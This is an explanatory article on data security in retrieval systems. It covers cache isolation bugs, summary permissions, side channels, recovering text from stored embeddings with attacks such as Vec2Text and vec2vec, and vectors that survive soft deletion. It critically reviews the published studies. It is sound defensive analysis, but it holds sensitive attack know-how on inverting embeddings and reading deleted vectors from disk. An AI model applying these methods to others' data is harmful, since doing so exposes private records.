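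Separate indexes don't help if tenants share a cache of finished answers. Spring AI has a semantic cache, which reuses a saved answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. It used a shortened hash to separate contexts, so unrelated contexts could receive each other's answers, according to Spring's *Semantic Cache Cross-Tenant Isolation Bypass via SHA-256 Truncation* (2026). *Cross-User Information Disclosure and Cache Poisoning in Spring AI Redis Semantic Cache* (Torres, 2026) reports another cache flaw, published on December 2, that could reveal one user's information to another. It affected all three current series of Spring AI, and no exploitation had been confirmed.

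### Summaries of documents with different readers

Many systems save summaries and search them alongside the original documents. If a summary draws on several documents, the safe rule is to show it only to people who may read all of them:

readers(summary) = readers(document 1) ∩ readers(document 2) ∩ …

The symbol ∩ means the people in both groups. If all 400 employees may read the travel policy but only six people in personnel may read its confidential annex, only those six should see a summary of both. Roles combine differently, because a user with two roles may read anything that either role permits. Software that applied the rule for roles to summaries would show all 400 employees a summary containing material from the annex.

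Showing a summary only to people who may read all of its source documents is safe, but it soon becomes impractical. If one of the documents is restricted to the finance department, there may be nobody who can see the summary. The company could write separate summaries for different groups, or have the model summarise the permitted documents each time someone asks, which is slower but uses current permissions. The rule can also be too strict. A company's total travel spending may be harmless to reveal even if individual expense claims are confidential, but someone with authority over the claims should decide that.

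Each saved summary also needs a list of its sources. Without one, the software can't identify which summaries to restrict when a person loses access to a document.

### What result counts and timing can reveal

A filter can hide a document's text and still reveal that the document exists. Suppose an employee searches for plans to close the Lyon office, and the software fetches ten chunks, removes the forbidden ones and shows the remaining two. The employee can infer that eight confidential chunks were close to the question. If the same search for the Porto office returns ten results, the difference suggests that something is happening in Lyon. A message such as "8 results hidden" makes the inference easier.

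The software can avoid this by continuing until it finds ten permitted chunks, but the Lyon search may then take longer than the Porto one. VEDA could create a similar difference because forbidden vectors affect whether it searches a mixed index more thoroughly. Confidential documents close to the query can therefore slow the search. An employee might not easily notice this in a chatbot, where the time the model takes to write an answer varies much more. A program that sent the same query to the database hundreds of times could average out much of that variation.

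Separate indexes that contain only permitted documents avoid both problems, because forbidden documents don't affect the search. To keep storage costs down, a company could build separate indexes only for its most sensitive subjects, such as layoffs and mergers.

### Permission to change and delete

HoneyBee and VEDA deal only with who may read a document. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found that data poisoning was the most common subject in RAG security research, at 28.4%, but much less of it covers rules for who may add, change or delete items in a vector index.

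Reading and deleting need separate rules. An HR analyst may need to read every HR document but probably shouldn't be able to delete any. If an application uses the same filter for both, even a correctly escaped request to delete everything labelled "HR" would remove the whole department's documents. The filter only selects items, so the program must also check whether the user may perform the requested action on them.

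The simplest protection is a separate database account for each task. If the search service uses a read-only account, an altered filter can still expose documents but can't delete them. A read-only account would have prevented the deletion in SecureLayer7's example if the employees' assistant had needed only to search. It wouldn't have fixed the Milvus flaw, because a service that deletes documents by ID needs permission to delete. That service should check the format of each ID and stop if a request would remove more items than expected.

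Permission to write is more complicated, because a chunk's labels also determine who can read it. Changing the confidential annex's label from "personnel" to "all staff" lets all staff read it, and making the reverse change to the travel policy hides it from nearly everyone, even though the text stays the same in both cases. Permission to correct a document's text therefore shouldn't automatically include permission to change its labels.

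Departmental labels can also limit the damage from a planted passage. If an employee in sales can add documents only under the "sales" label, a false limit on hotel spending will reach the sales team but not the rest of the company. This works only if the ingestion software sets the label from the author's account. If it accepts the label that comes with the document, the employee can choose "all staff".

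## Recovering text from stored vectors

Permission filters limit what a search returns, but they don't protect vectors from someone who can copy them out of storage. Often the database keeps each chunk's text beside its vector, so an intruder can read it directly. But some companies keep the text on their own computers and send only the vectors to a hosted search service, which returns the matching chunk's ID. Backups, caches and transfers between programs may also contain vectors without their text. The danger from such copies depends on how much text someone can reconstruct from a vector of about a thousand numbers.

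A short text can sometimes be recovered word for word from its vector. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack called Vec2Text, which recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly from vectors made by GTR-base, an open embedding model.

### Guessing, comparing and correcting

No formula runs an embedding model, or encoder, backwards. Vec2Text instead searches for a text whose vector matches the stolen one:

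x̂ = the text x that maximises cos( φ(x), e )

Here e is the stolen vector and φ is the encoder, which the attacker must be able to run. Nobody could try every possible text, so the attacker trains two models to make good guesses. The first generates a text from the stolen vector alone. The attacker embeds this guess with φ, then gives the second model the guess, its vector, the stolen vector and the difference between the two vectors. The second model generates a corrected text, and the attacker repeats the correction step with the new text.

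One of the test sentences gave the birth date, birthplace and profession of the German glass artist Nabo Gass. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong date and town, and its similarity to the target was 0.85. The second had the right year and profession, the third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact. An attacker can tell that a guess is correct when its similarity reaches 1, because two different texts almost never share a vector.

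In one test, 50 rounds of correction recovered 52.0% of texts exactly, but only 4.2% when the model wasn't given the vectors of its own guesses for comparison. Reaching 92% also required keeping several candidate texts at each round.

The attack is cheap to prepare if the encoder is public, because the attacker can make training pairs by embedding any public text. Morris and colleagues put the cost of embedding 5 million passages with OpenAI's service at $35. Training their slowest model took about two days on four graphics processors.

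Longer texts are much harder to recover exactly. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, exact recovery fell from 60.9% for passages of about 32 tokens to 8.0% for passages of about 81 tokens, which is shorter than many chunks. The longer reconstructions still got most of the words right, with a word-level F1 score of 84 out of 100.

An attacker may not need the exact text. Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on hospital notes cut to 32 tokens, into which other researchers had inserted invented patient names. It recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names. One inexact reconstruction changed the surname Arntson to Arpson but kept the fact that the infant was intubated.

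In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), Elaasar and Lopes repeated the attack on newer commercial encoders, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts, 24.5% of general ones, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets, ignoring capitalization. The health prompts were not patient records, and many may have followed common patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which would make them easier to guess.

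These figures probably understate what a patient attacker could achieve. Elaasar and Lopes also tested GTR-base and recovered only 9.0% of short Wikipedia passages, compared with 92% in the original study. They trained on web passages instead of Wikipedia, allowed 5 corrections instead of 50, and kept only one candidate at a time.

### What later attacks no longer need

Vec2Text requires separate training for each encoder. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares it with newer attacks that don't. ZSInvert (2025) uses an ordinary language model to write candidate texts, embeds them and repeatedly rewrites those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen vector.

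*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is meant to recover text without the very large number of queries that such searches usually take. The attacker sends some candidate texts to the victim's encoder and uses the results to keep improving a formula that converts vectors between that encoder's space and the space of the attacker's own encoder. The attacker can then score further candidates locally. The attack needs no leaked pairs of texts and vectors, and no training text from the victim's field.

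*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes another method, which uses a small model that must be trained for each encoder but needs no access to the encoder during the attack. A company that runs an embedding service therefore couldn't detect the attack by watching for a burst of similar queries.

All these methods assume that the attacker knows which encoder made the vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, vec2vec, that doesn't require this knowledge. It translates a collection of vectors from an unknown encoder into the space of an encoder that the attacker can run. The attacker needs to know only what kind of data the vectors represent, such as English text, and doesn't need any of the matching texts.

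This is possible because different encoders arrange texts in similar ways. If two texts are close together in one space, they are usually close in the other. To learn the translation, vec2vec trains a network to meet several conditions:

- A second network can't distinguish the translated vectors from genuine vectors of the known encoder.
- Translating a vector there and back returns it to roughly where it started.
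- Pairs of vectors keep their similarities to each other after translation.

Jha and colleagues trained most of their translators on a million vectors from each of two encoders, using different texts for each encoder. For one pair of encoders, the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated vector 92% of the time. This fell to 81% with 50,000 vectors from the unknown encoder and to 1% with 10,000. A company with a small index therefore has some protection from this method if nobody can identify its encoder.

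However, identifying the encoder may be easy. Raelijohn and colleagues showed that an attacker can do it from search results alone if the documents are public and the encoder is on a list of candidates. The attacker indexes the same documents with each candidate, sends the same queries to the real system, and eliminates every candidate that returns different documents. Meaningless strings of letters and commands such as "Short answer only" can work well as queries because different encoders tend to place different documents closest to them.

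### Exact text, names and topics

The published success rates measure quite different things. A high figure for vec2vec, for instance, doesn't mean that it recovers whole sentences.

| Attack | Attacker's knowledge | Encoder | Text | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | Encoder known and available | GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | Exact text, 92% |
| Vec2Text | Encoder known and available | text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages, about 32 tokens | Exact text, 60.9% |
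| Vec2Text | Encoder known and available | text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages, about 81 tokens | Exact text, 8.0% |
| Vec2Text | Encoder known and available | GTR-base | Hospital notes, 32 tokens | Full names, 89%; exact text, 26% |
| Vec2Text, 5 rounds | Encoder known and available | text-embedding-3-small | Health prompts, 60–80 characters | Exact text apart from capitals, 47.4% |
| vec2vec, then inversion | Vectors only, encoder unknown | Best pair tested | 50 company emails | Some information about the email, up to 80% |
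| vec2vec, then label matching | Vectors only, encoder unknown | Pairs from different model families | Patient records | At least one correct disease in ten guesses, 9–36% |

For the emails, GPT-4o judged whether each reconstruction revealed anything about the original. One email listed trades for somebody called John, and its reconstruction mentioned future transactions and "John G". This leaks some information, but would be of little use to someone who wanted the list of trades.

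### Adding noise

The simplest protection is to add a small random amount to every number in a vector before storing it. Morris and colleagues tested this with GTR-base:

stored vector = φ(x) + λ × random noise

At λ = 0.01, search quality fell by about 2%, while the score for matching runs of words between the reconstruction and the original fell to 13% of its former value. This is more noise than it may seem. GTR-base vectors have 768 numbers, so the noise has a typical length of

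0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28

which is over a quarter of the length of a vector of length 1. At λ = 0.1, the noise is almost three times as long as the vector, and search stopped working almost entirely.

The attack had been trained only on vectors without noise, so the result at λ = 0.01 may make the trade-off look better than it is. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on noisy vectors might restore some of the attack's accuracy. If the company embeds the same text several times with fresh noise, an attacker could also average the copies. Averaging nine copies would reduce the noise to a third of its original level.

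Noise also can't hide a text's general subject without spoiling the search. If a question about hotel limits still finds the travel policy, an attacker with the same encoder can ask the same question and see which vector is closest. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about medical records, whose clinical area may remain visible even when the wording doesn't.

### Why rotating the vectors isn't enough

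A company can instead apply a secret transformation that keeps the distances between vectors, such as a rotation. Suppose it turns the vectors from the earlier two-number example by 90°:

| Item | Original vector | Stored or sent vector | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | – |
| Chunk A | (0.9, 0.436) | (−0.436, 0.9) | 0.9 |
| Chunk B | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 |

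The scores are the same as before, so search works just as well. Vec2Text wouldn't work on the stored vectors, because the encoder would never produce them from the same texts. But anyone who learns the original vector of chunk A can compare it with the stored one, see that the company turned it by 90°, and turn B's vector back too. With real vectors, this takes more than one pair of original and stored vectors, because they can be turned in many more directions.

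*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, published in November 2026, measures how many pairs an attacker needs. It tests the designs mentioned earlier that give each access policy its own secret transformation of the vectors. In these designs, a trusted server holds the keys and transforms the vectors and queries, and an outside provider stores the results.

One of the systems, Trans-RAG, uses a different rotation for each policy, with some noise and a further distortion. Another attaches a block of extra numbers, called an anchor, to every vector. Documents under the same policy share an anchor, and the anchors of different policies are at right angles. If M is the anchor's length and the original vectors have length 1, the similarities become:

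same policy = ( cos(q, x) + M² ) / (1 + M²)

different policy ≤ 1 / (1 + M²)

The cosine can't be lower than −1, so every document under the right policy ranks above every other document if M² − 1 > 1, or M² > 2. If M is very large, though, dividing by 1 + M² shrinks the differences between documents until the computer rounds them away. With the setting in the anchor system's published code, a database that ranks by cosine found only 2% of the relevant documents.

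The third system uses distance-comparison-preserving encryption (DCPE), which scrambles vectors but still lets a server compare approximately how close two of them are to a query. DCPE scales the vectors by a secret amount and adds noise, and the tested version also shuffles the numbers within each vector.

The test used 360 queries on a collection of 3,600 medical documents under nine policies. Every query returned at least one forbidden document without protection, but none did when any of the three transformations was applied.

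In the main tests, the attacker is a user who is allowed to read documents under one policy and wants to read those under another. The provider gives the attacker pairs of original and transformed vectors from the second policy. The attacker estimates the transformation from these pairs with least squares, a standard method for finding the formula that best fits a set of examples. An attack succeeds if searches using the estimated transformation return at least 80% of the top-10 results that the real one returns.

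| Protection | Pairs needed to recover original vectors | Pairs needed to forge a query |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-RAG | 300–400 | 500–1,800 |
| Anchors | 200–300 | 200–300 |
| DCPE | 300–400 | 500–1,200 |
| Trans-RAG and anchors together | 200–400 | 500–1,800 |

The ranges cover three encoders, whose vectors have 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers. Recovering text from longer vectors took little more effort because text vectors don't spread evenly in all directions. Even for the largest encoder, 291 directions accounted for 90% of the variation.

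The anchor system is weaker than its row suggests because it uses the same rotation for every policy. A user can learn the rotation from documents they are allowed to read, and then needs just one pair from the forbidden policy to work out that policy's anchor.

How often an attacker would get hundreds of pairs is debatable. The study presents this as a test of what protection remains once the pairs leak. A provider that knows which public documents a customer has indexed could embed them itself, but would still have to match each document to its stored vector.

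The attack also recovers only vectors, so the attacker would still have to run something like Vec2Text on them to get text, which the study didn't try. The noise in Trans-RAG and DCPE might make that step harder. It kept the recovered vectors from matching the originals perfectly (they shared at most 86% to 93% of search results), and even modest noise badly damaged Vec2Text's reconstructions.

Even without any pairs, the provider can learn which documents share a policy. When the researchers grouped the transformed vectors by position, the groups matched the policies with a score of 0.97 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Unprotected vectors scored about zero, so in this respect the protection made things worse. The groups form because text vectors from one encoder tend to lie around a common average, and each key moves that average to a different place.

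The study suggests changing the keys from time to time, so that fewer pairs are available for each key, and having the trusted server authenticate every query. Authentication would block forged queries but wouldn't stop anyone from recovering vectors.

### Learning from which records come back

A company could encrypt its records so that the provider can't read any text, vector, query or label, but many such systems still let the provider see which records each search returns. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, November 2026) shows how the provider can use this to infer what the records are about.

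Their attack, SAGE, relies on similar records often appearing in the same results. Suppose a hospital has seven encrypted records, and the provider sees five searches return these sets:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7}, {4, 5, 6}

For each pair of records, SAGE divides the number of searches that returned both by the number that returned either:

- Records 1 and 2 appeared together in two of three searches, which gives 2/3.
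- Records 5 and 6 appeared together in both of their searches, which gives 1.
- Records 4 and 5 appeared together in one of four searches, which gives 1/4.

The records fall into two groups, 1 to 4 and 5 to 7, with a weak link between them. The provider doesn't yet know that one group is mostly cardiology and the other dermatology. To label the groups, one version of SAGE uses an estimate of each category's share, based for example on public statistics about how common certain diagnoses are. The other uses a few records whose labels are already known, perhaps because they also appear in a public catalogue.

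Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on news articles, questions from Yahoo Answers, medical exam questions and photographs. The provider watched 2,000 searches that each returned 100 records. The table shows how often SAGE assigned the right category to a record, compared with always guessing the largest category.

| Collection | Categories | Guessing the largest | SAGE, shares known | SAGE, 1% of labels known | The same, on an encrypted system |
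|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 4 | 45.1% | 66.9% | 84.3% | 84.2% |
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 31.8% | 36.1% | 64.9% | 64.7% |
| Medical exam questions | 21 | 9.6% | 7.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| Photographs | 100 | 5.3% | 1.9% | 27.8% | 27.1% |

When it knew only the shares, SAGE did worse than guessing on the medical questions and photographs. It still found meaningful groups but often gave them the wrong names. Knowing 1% of the labels was much more useful. After only 100 searches, SAGE correctly labelled 80.0% of the news articles it had seen. It also named the right category for 87.4% of users' news queries in the main test.

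The last column comes from Quiver, a real search system that supports DCPE, at the strongest noise setting tested. In this case, adding noise harmed users much more than the attacker. Searches missed 23% to 31% of the records they should have returned, but the attack lost less than one percentage point. The wrong results were presumably still about similar subjects.

Replacing each record's number with a permanent code name doesn't help, because the provider can recognise the code name when it reappears. Changing the code names after every 50 to 500 searches weakened SAGE considerably, unless the provider could identify its known records again after each change. The researchers assumed that the provider couldn't link old and new code names, but a real system would have to ensure this.

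Other systems hide which records a search returns. Some use private information retrieval, which lets a customer fetch a record without revealing to the server which one. SAGE doesn't work on these systems, but they need more computation or communication, or are harder to deploy. SAGE is also less of a worry for a company whose searches return only a few chunks, because it generally did worse with very small result sets.

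### Who should be allowed to read vectors

Organizations should treat permission to read unprotected vectors as permission to read the text they came from. If only six people may read the annex on executives' allowances, only those six and the administrators who already have access to the text should be able to copy its vectors. The same applies to backups, test copies and vectors left in storage after a deletion. Morris and colleagues recommend treating vectors as highly sensitive private data, and Elaasar and Lopes advise giving them the same access controls and retention rules as their source text.

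This overstates what an attacker can do today with many chunks. No published figure here shows reliable exact recovery of a full paragraph. An attacker might learn that expensive hotel rooms need a director's approval, but not whether the limit is €150 or €1,500. With vectors from an unknown encoder, they may get only a subject or a name, and with well-encrypted vectors perhaps only a category.

An attacker who can run the encoder can test guesses about the text behind a stolen vector without reconstructing it. If a company sends every employee the same salary letter with a different amount, the attacker could embed a version for each likely amount and see which is closest to the stolen vector. Nobody has tested this example, but it uses the same comparison as Vec2Text, and the attacker has far less to guess.

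A stolen copy also remains exposed to later attacks. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers removed the need for separate training, leaked pairs and, for partial recovery, knowledge of the encoder. Changing the encoder, keys or passwords doesn't protect vectors that have already been copied. It therefore makes sense to apply the stricter rule even to long chunks that current attacks can't recover exactly.

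## Deleted records that remain in the index

If an administrator deletes the confidential annex to the travel policy, the assistant will usually stop quoting it at once. But the annex's vectors may stay in the index file long afterwards, because most databases that use HNSW start with a soft deletion. They mark the item so that searches skip it, and remove its data later or not at all. Anyone who copies the file while the vectors remain can try to turn them back into text.

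### Why databases mark items first

Removing a vector from an HNSW index can cut paths that searches use. If the only path from the chunks about flights to a chunk about hotels ran through the annex, a search that starts from the flight chunks might miss the hotel chunk, even though nobody deleted it.

Before the software could connect the annex's neighbours to each other, it would have to find them. Each vector's record lists only the links that lead out of it, and because HNSW trims long lists of links, a vector may link to the annex without the annex linking back. *MERIT* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to find these incoming links. The database can store a second list for every vector, which doubles the link data, or it can search for the links at each deletion, which is slow. On a collection of 10 million vectors, adding a vector to an HNSW index took 0.022 milliseconds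 on average, and deleting one with an existing repair method took 0.048. With Vamana, a similar index without layers, adding took 0.072 milliseconds and deleting took 0.217 or 1.009, depending on the method.

Marking an item as deleted takes almost no time, and searches can still pass through it. The index in *FreshDiskANN* (2021) marks deletions this way and repairs its links in a batch once deletions reach perhaps 1–10% of its size. Until then, searches waste some computation on vectors they can't return.

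*How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?* (Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui, 2025) compares how deletion methods affect speed and search accuracy in an HNSW index. The tests repeatedly deleted a batch of vectors and added the same number of new ones. Marking vectors as deleted was the fastest method, but accuracy fell with each batch. When vectors and their links were removed without repair, accuracy fell at first and then levelled off. Rebuilding the whole index kept searches most accurate.

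In one test, researchers replaced 100,000 of 500,000 vectors at a time. Without repair, the true nearest vector was among the ten results at least 81.6% of the time. To keep that figure at about 84%, they had to alternate between marking one batch as deleted and rebuilding the index.

### Repairing the links

*Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) proves that one repair would preserve almost every search route: link all the deleted vector's neighbours to one another. A search that used to pass through the deleted vector then continues as before. But 32 neighbours would need up to

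32 × 31 / 2 = 496

links between them, which would slow later searches. The paper's practical method, SPatch, therefore scores each possible link and keeps only the best. If p is the deleted vector and u and v are two of its neighbours, the score is

w′(u, v) = w(u, v) + w(u, p) × w(p, v) / W

where w is larger for vectors that are closer together, and W is the total for all of p's links. The second term stands for the lost route from u through p to v.

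MERIT, the method Wu and colleagues propose, uses a search of limited length to find links to the deleted vector, then reconnects the neighbours it finds. It also gives the deleted vector a new version number. Any link the search misses keeps the old number, so later searches ignore it. Deleting a vector this way takes about as much work as adding one.

*Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) describes a simpler option in HNSW's published code, which replaces a vector marked as deleted with a new one and reconnects the neighbours. This overwrites the old vector, but only when somebody adds a new one. Repeated updates can also leave a vector that no route leads to, so searches can't find the record even though it is still in storage and nobody deleted it.

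### When databases remove the data

Vendors' current documentation gives very different schedules for physical removal:

| System | What happens at deletion | What later removes the data |
|---|---|---|
| Weaviate | It marks the object | A cleanup, every 300 seconds by default |
| Qdrant | It marks the item | The next rebuild of that part of the collection |
| Pinecone | It writes new files and leaves the old ones | A cleanup every four hours for each part of the database, and a broader one each week |
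| OpenSearch | It marks the document | A merge of the index's parts, which an administrator can force |
| FAISS (HNSW index) | It has no delete function | The owner builds a new index |

Weaviate's *Vector Indexing* says that the cleanup repairs the links and deletes the objects "for good". However, administrators can set how many objects must be marked as deleted before a cleanup runs. Weaviate's *Vector index* suggests a minimum of one million for very large indexes, so one person's record could remain until a million objects have been marked. Weaviate's *Storage* says that the documents themselves are in a separate store, which drops outdated versions when it merges its files. One user reported in *Storage Size Not Reducing After Deleting Content Chunks in Weaviate* that disk use hadn't fallen even after cleanup.

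Qdrant divides a collection into segments. In an example from Qdrant's *Optimizer*, a cleanup rebuilds a segment once it holds at least 1,000 items and more than 20% of them are marked as deleted. In a segment of 100,000 chunks, an annex of 30 chunks wouldn't come close to that threshold. An administrator can speed up the removal of marked items by lowering the threshold, or by changing an index setting that makes Qdrant rebuild the older segments, since any rebuild drops marked items, but either method takes a lot of computing to remove one annex.

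Pinecone, which runs a hosted vector database, never changes a file in place, because other machines may still be reading it. Its cleanup program checks twice that nothing uses an old file and postpones the deletion if there is any doubt. If a customer deletes a whole index or namespace (a named division of an index), Pinecone keeps it recoverable for 30 days.

In OpenSearch, a general search database, deleted documents stay in the graph of links until a merge, as a reply in the forum thread *Removing items from k-NN index* confirms. Chroma's *Delete data* says that the embeddings, documents and metadata "will be deleted", which could mean either erasing them or only marking them as deleted. Chroma's *Vacuum* describes a command that shrinks the database and adds that most users rarely need it. Shrinking the database does not guarantee that a particular vector is gone. None of these processes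 removes records from a backup that a customer made before the deletion.

### Reading deleted vectors from disk

*Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) tested what an intruder could learn from the vectors left behind. The researchers loaded 5,000 Wikipedia passages into each of three systems, Chroma, FAISS and Weaviate, and deleted 10% of the passages. They then bypassed the normal interfaces and read the files directly, as someone with a stolen disk or backup could.

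Chroma no longer returned the deleted passages, but the team recovered all 500 vectors, practically identical to the originals, from its index file. They also recovered all 500 from FAISS, which is less surprising because its HNSW index has no delete function, so no delete command had been issued.

The evidence for Weaviate is much weaker, because the team couldn't read its storage format and extracted no vectors. They saw only that the database grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, and took this as a sign that the vectors were still there. But Weaviate logs each change, including deletions, so the files could grow even if a cleanup later removed the vectors. A better test would be to wait for the cleanup and the log's compaction to finish, then search the files for known vectors.

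The researchers next used Vec2Text, the inversion attack described earlier, to turn the vectors back into text. They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Reconstructions of the deleted Wikipedia passages averaged 0.207, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

The study compares the attack's score of 0.207 with a score of zero for encrypted vectors, which makes the attack look more successful than it was. In another test, the team added enough noise to erase the original vectors, and the output still scored about 0.073, because any fluent English text shares some common words with a Wikipedia passage. So only about 0.13 of the 0.207 came from the deleted vectors.

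The zero for encrypted vectors probably has a technical cause. If software reads encrypted bytes as decimal numbers, about one number in 256 is invalid. A vector of 768 numbers has a

1 − (255/256)^768 ≈ 95%

chance of containing at least one, which can be enough to stop a model from producing any sensible output. This doesn't cast doubt on the encryption, but it makes random vectors a fairer baseline.

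The baseline also affects the results for compressed vectors. Storing 8 bits per number reduced the score to 0.193, product quantisation to 0.162 and a single bit per number to 0.123. By the study's calculation, these methods preserve 93%, 78% and 59% of the original score. With a baseline of 0.073 instead of zero, they preserve about 90%, 66% and 37% of what the attack recovered.

### Names, places and medical details

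A reconstruction can get most words wrong and still reveal who a record is about. The team looked for specific details in 98 Wikipedia passages about living people and in 1,000 invented clinical records:

| Records | Detail | Recovered | What guessing would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people | Places | 46.4% | Unknown |
| Living people | Names | 25.5% | Unknown, probably very low |
| Living people | Organisations | 6.2% | Unknown |
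| Clinical | Gender | 73.4% | About 50% |
| Clinical | First name | 65.0% | Unknown, probably low |
| Clinical | Last name | 49.9% | Close to zero |
| Clinical | Diagnosis | 28.0% | Depends on how many diagnoses the records used |
| Clinical | Drug | 3.4% | Unknown |
| Clinical | Date of birth or record number | 0% | Close to zero |

The surnames are the strongest result. When the team gave Vec2Text 200 vectors of pure noise, 42% of the outputs contained a person's name, but none had the right surname. The gender figure is weaker evidence, though it sounds more alarming, because random guessing would get about half right. The 46.4% for places is also hard to interpret, since a model that often writes "United States" will sometimes be correct.

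A smaller test addresses part of this problem. The researchers chose the 50 deleted records that had the most unusual names and places and were not mentioned in any remaining record. Vec2Text recovered a correct detail from 9 of them.

The attack scored only 0.005 to 0.009 on real hospital notes, well below the score for noise on Wikipedia. After further training on medical text and a more thorough search, it scored 0.232, but this counts only the records that the team kept in the comparison. On records from Synthea, a program that generates fictional patient histories, the attack recovered age and gender every time. The study compares this result only with encrypted vectors, so it is unclear how much of it came from wording common to all the records.

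An attacker could also use deleted vectors of photographs to identify people. The team compared each deleted face vector with labelled vectors still in the index for the same 158 people. This identified the right person for 99.2% of the deleted images, against 0.6% by chance, but didn't reconstruct any faces.

### Destroying the key

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a remedy based on cryptographic erasure, which makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of the key. In their version, called epoch key rotation, each user has a separate key. When a user asks for deletion, the software encrypts that user's vectors, discards the key and creates a new one for later data. It also signs a record of the event. Processing 500 vectors took 2.5 milliseconds.

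The method encrypts vectors only at deletion, so they are readable in the index until then. Encrypting a vector and immediately throwing away the key has much the same effect as overwriting the vector with random numbers, which needs no key. The signature covers the user's ID, the old and new key periods and the time. It therefore shows only that the company stated that it had replaced the key, not that the data are unreadable.

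This matters for the study's comparison with rebuilding. The researchers gave a full rebuild the same score as soft deletion, 0.207, because an intruder who had copied the old index could still read it. They gave key destruction a score of zero, but for vectors taken after the encryption. An intruder who had copied the index earlier could read those vectors too, as they acknowledge in their discussion of limitations. A fair comparison has to use the same moment for every method:

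| Method | Copy made before deletion | Copy made after the method has finished |
|---|---|---|
| Soft deletion | Readable | Readable |
| Full rebuild | Readable | Deleted vectors absent, if the old file is gone |
| Encryption at deletion, then key destruction | Readable | Unreadable |
| Encryption from the start, then key destruction | Unreadable without the key | Unreadable |

The main reason to use cryptographic erasure is that destroying a key also makes the copies in earlier backups unreadable. For this to work, a company would have to encrypt every vector before first writing it to disk. It would also have to keep the keys out of its ordinary backups, because restoring last month's backup would otherwise restore the key as well. Searches still need readable vectors, so the software would have to decrypt them in memory, where an intruder with full control of the machine could copy them.

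Deleting a key also may not destroy it. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that SQLite, a common small database, leaves a deleted key in its file until something overwrites it. They recommend hardware that keeps keys separate from the rest of the system. With per-user keys, destroying one person's key could also erase information about another person mentioned in the same chunk.

Destroying encryption keys doesn't repair the index either. In the researchers' test, the encrypted vectors stayed in the graph and recall fell from 100% to 90.4%, so the company would still need to remove those vectors and repair the links.

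### The secret-rotation test

The study also examines a secret rotation of every vector as an alternative to encryption. When the researchers rotated 500 deleted vectors and ran Vec2Text on them, the score fell from 0.207 to 0.073, about the same as for noise, so the attack recovered practically nothing. Reversing the rotation with the secret key raised the score to 0.215.

They conclude that rotation fails if an intruder can find the key in the server's settings. Encryption also fails in that situation, but the test compares a rotation whose key still exists with encryption whose key is gone.

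A better reason to prefer encryption is that each person's vectors can have a separate key, which a company can destroy without disabling search for everybody else. Rotation doesn't allow this, because all the vectors in a search index normally need the same rotation for a query to find them. Encryption also avoids rotation's other weakness, described earlier, that an attacker with enough original vectors can undo the rotation without the key.

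### Do deleted records still influence searches?

*Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that a deleted record continues to influence later searches, and that someone with ordinary access to the search service can detect this.

The idea is plausible because adding the annex to an HNSW index changes the links between nearby vectors, and deleting it doesn't necessarily restore them. The paper therefore defines erasure as complete when searches after deletion give statistically the same results as they would in an index that had never held the record.

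The researchers tested 18 invented personal records in a collection of 500, using three random seeds, which gave 54 comparisons. For each one, they found a query that returned the target record first. They averaged the vectors of the top five results, deleted the record, ran the query again and averaged the new top five:

drift = | average before − average after |

In Chroma, deleting the target record caused a median drift of 0.1522, compared with 0.0412 for deleting a similar record that hadn't been in the top five. Deleting the target caused more drift in 53 of the 54 comparisons. The paper interprets this difference as the influence of the deleted record.

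But this measure compares the results before and after deletion, while their definition compares the results after deletion with those of an index that never held the record. Even a perfect deletion changes the average, because another record takes the target's place in the results.

The paper illustrates the problem with a three-result example in which the target is (0.9, 0.2) and its replacement is (0.5, 0.6). The last row adds the comparison the definition requires, assuming the search finds the closest vectors correctly.

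| Index | Vectors returned | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | (0.9, 0.2), (0.7, 0.4), (0.8, 0.1) | (0.800, 0.233) |
| After deletion | (0.7, 0.4), (0.8, 0.1), (0.5, 0.6) | (0.667, 0.367) |
| Never held the target | (0.7, 0.4), (0.8, 0.1), (0.5, 0.6) | (0.667, 0.367) |

The drift between the first two rows is about 0.188, which the paper attributes to the target's old links. The drift between the last two is zero. If one result x leaves the top k and another result r replaces it, then

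drift = | x − r | / k

and the links don't enter into it. This formula also predicts that drift will shrink as k grows, which is what the researchers observed.

If only one of the five results changed, a drift of 0.1522 implies a distance of 0.76 between the deleted record and its replacement, which is a cosine similarity of about 0.71 for vectors of length 1. Two records on similar subjects could easily be that far apart, so the main result can be explained without a hidden influence.

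The comparison with a similar record doesn't solve this. The researchers always deleted the first result in one condition and a record outside the top five in the other. With an exact search, the second kind of deletion would cause no drift. The 0.0412 drift is more interesting than the headline figure because it might reflect a real change in the links, but it could also come from something else in the procedure. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

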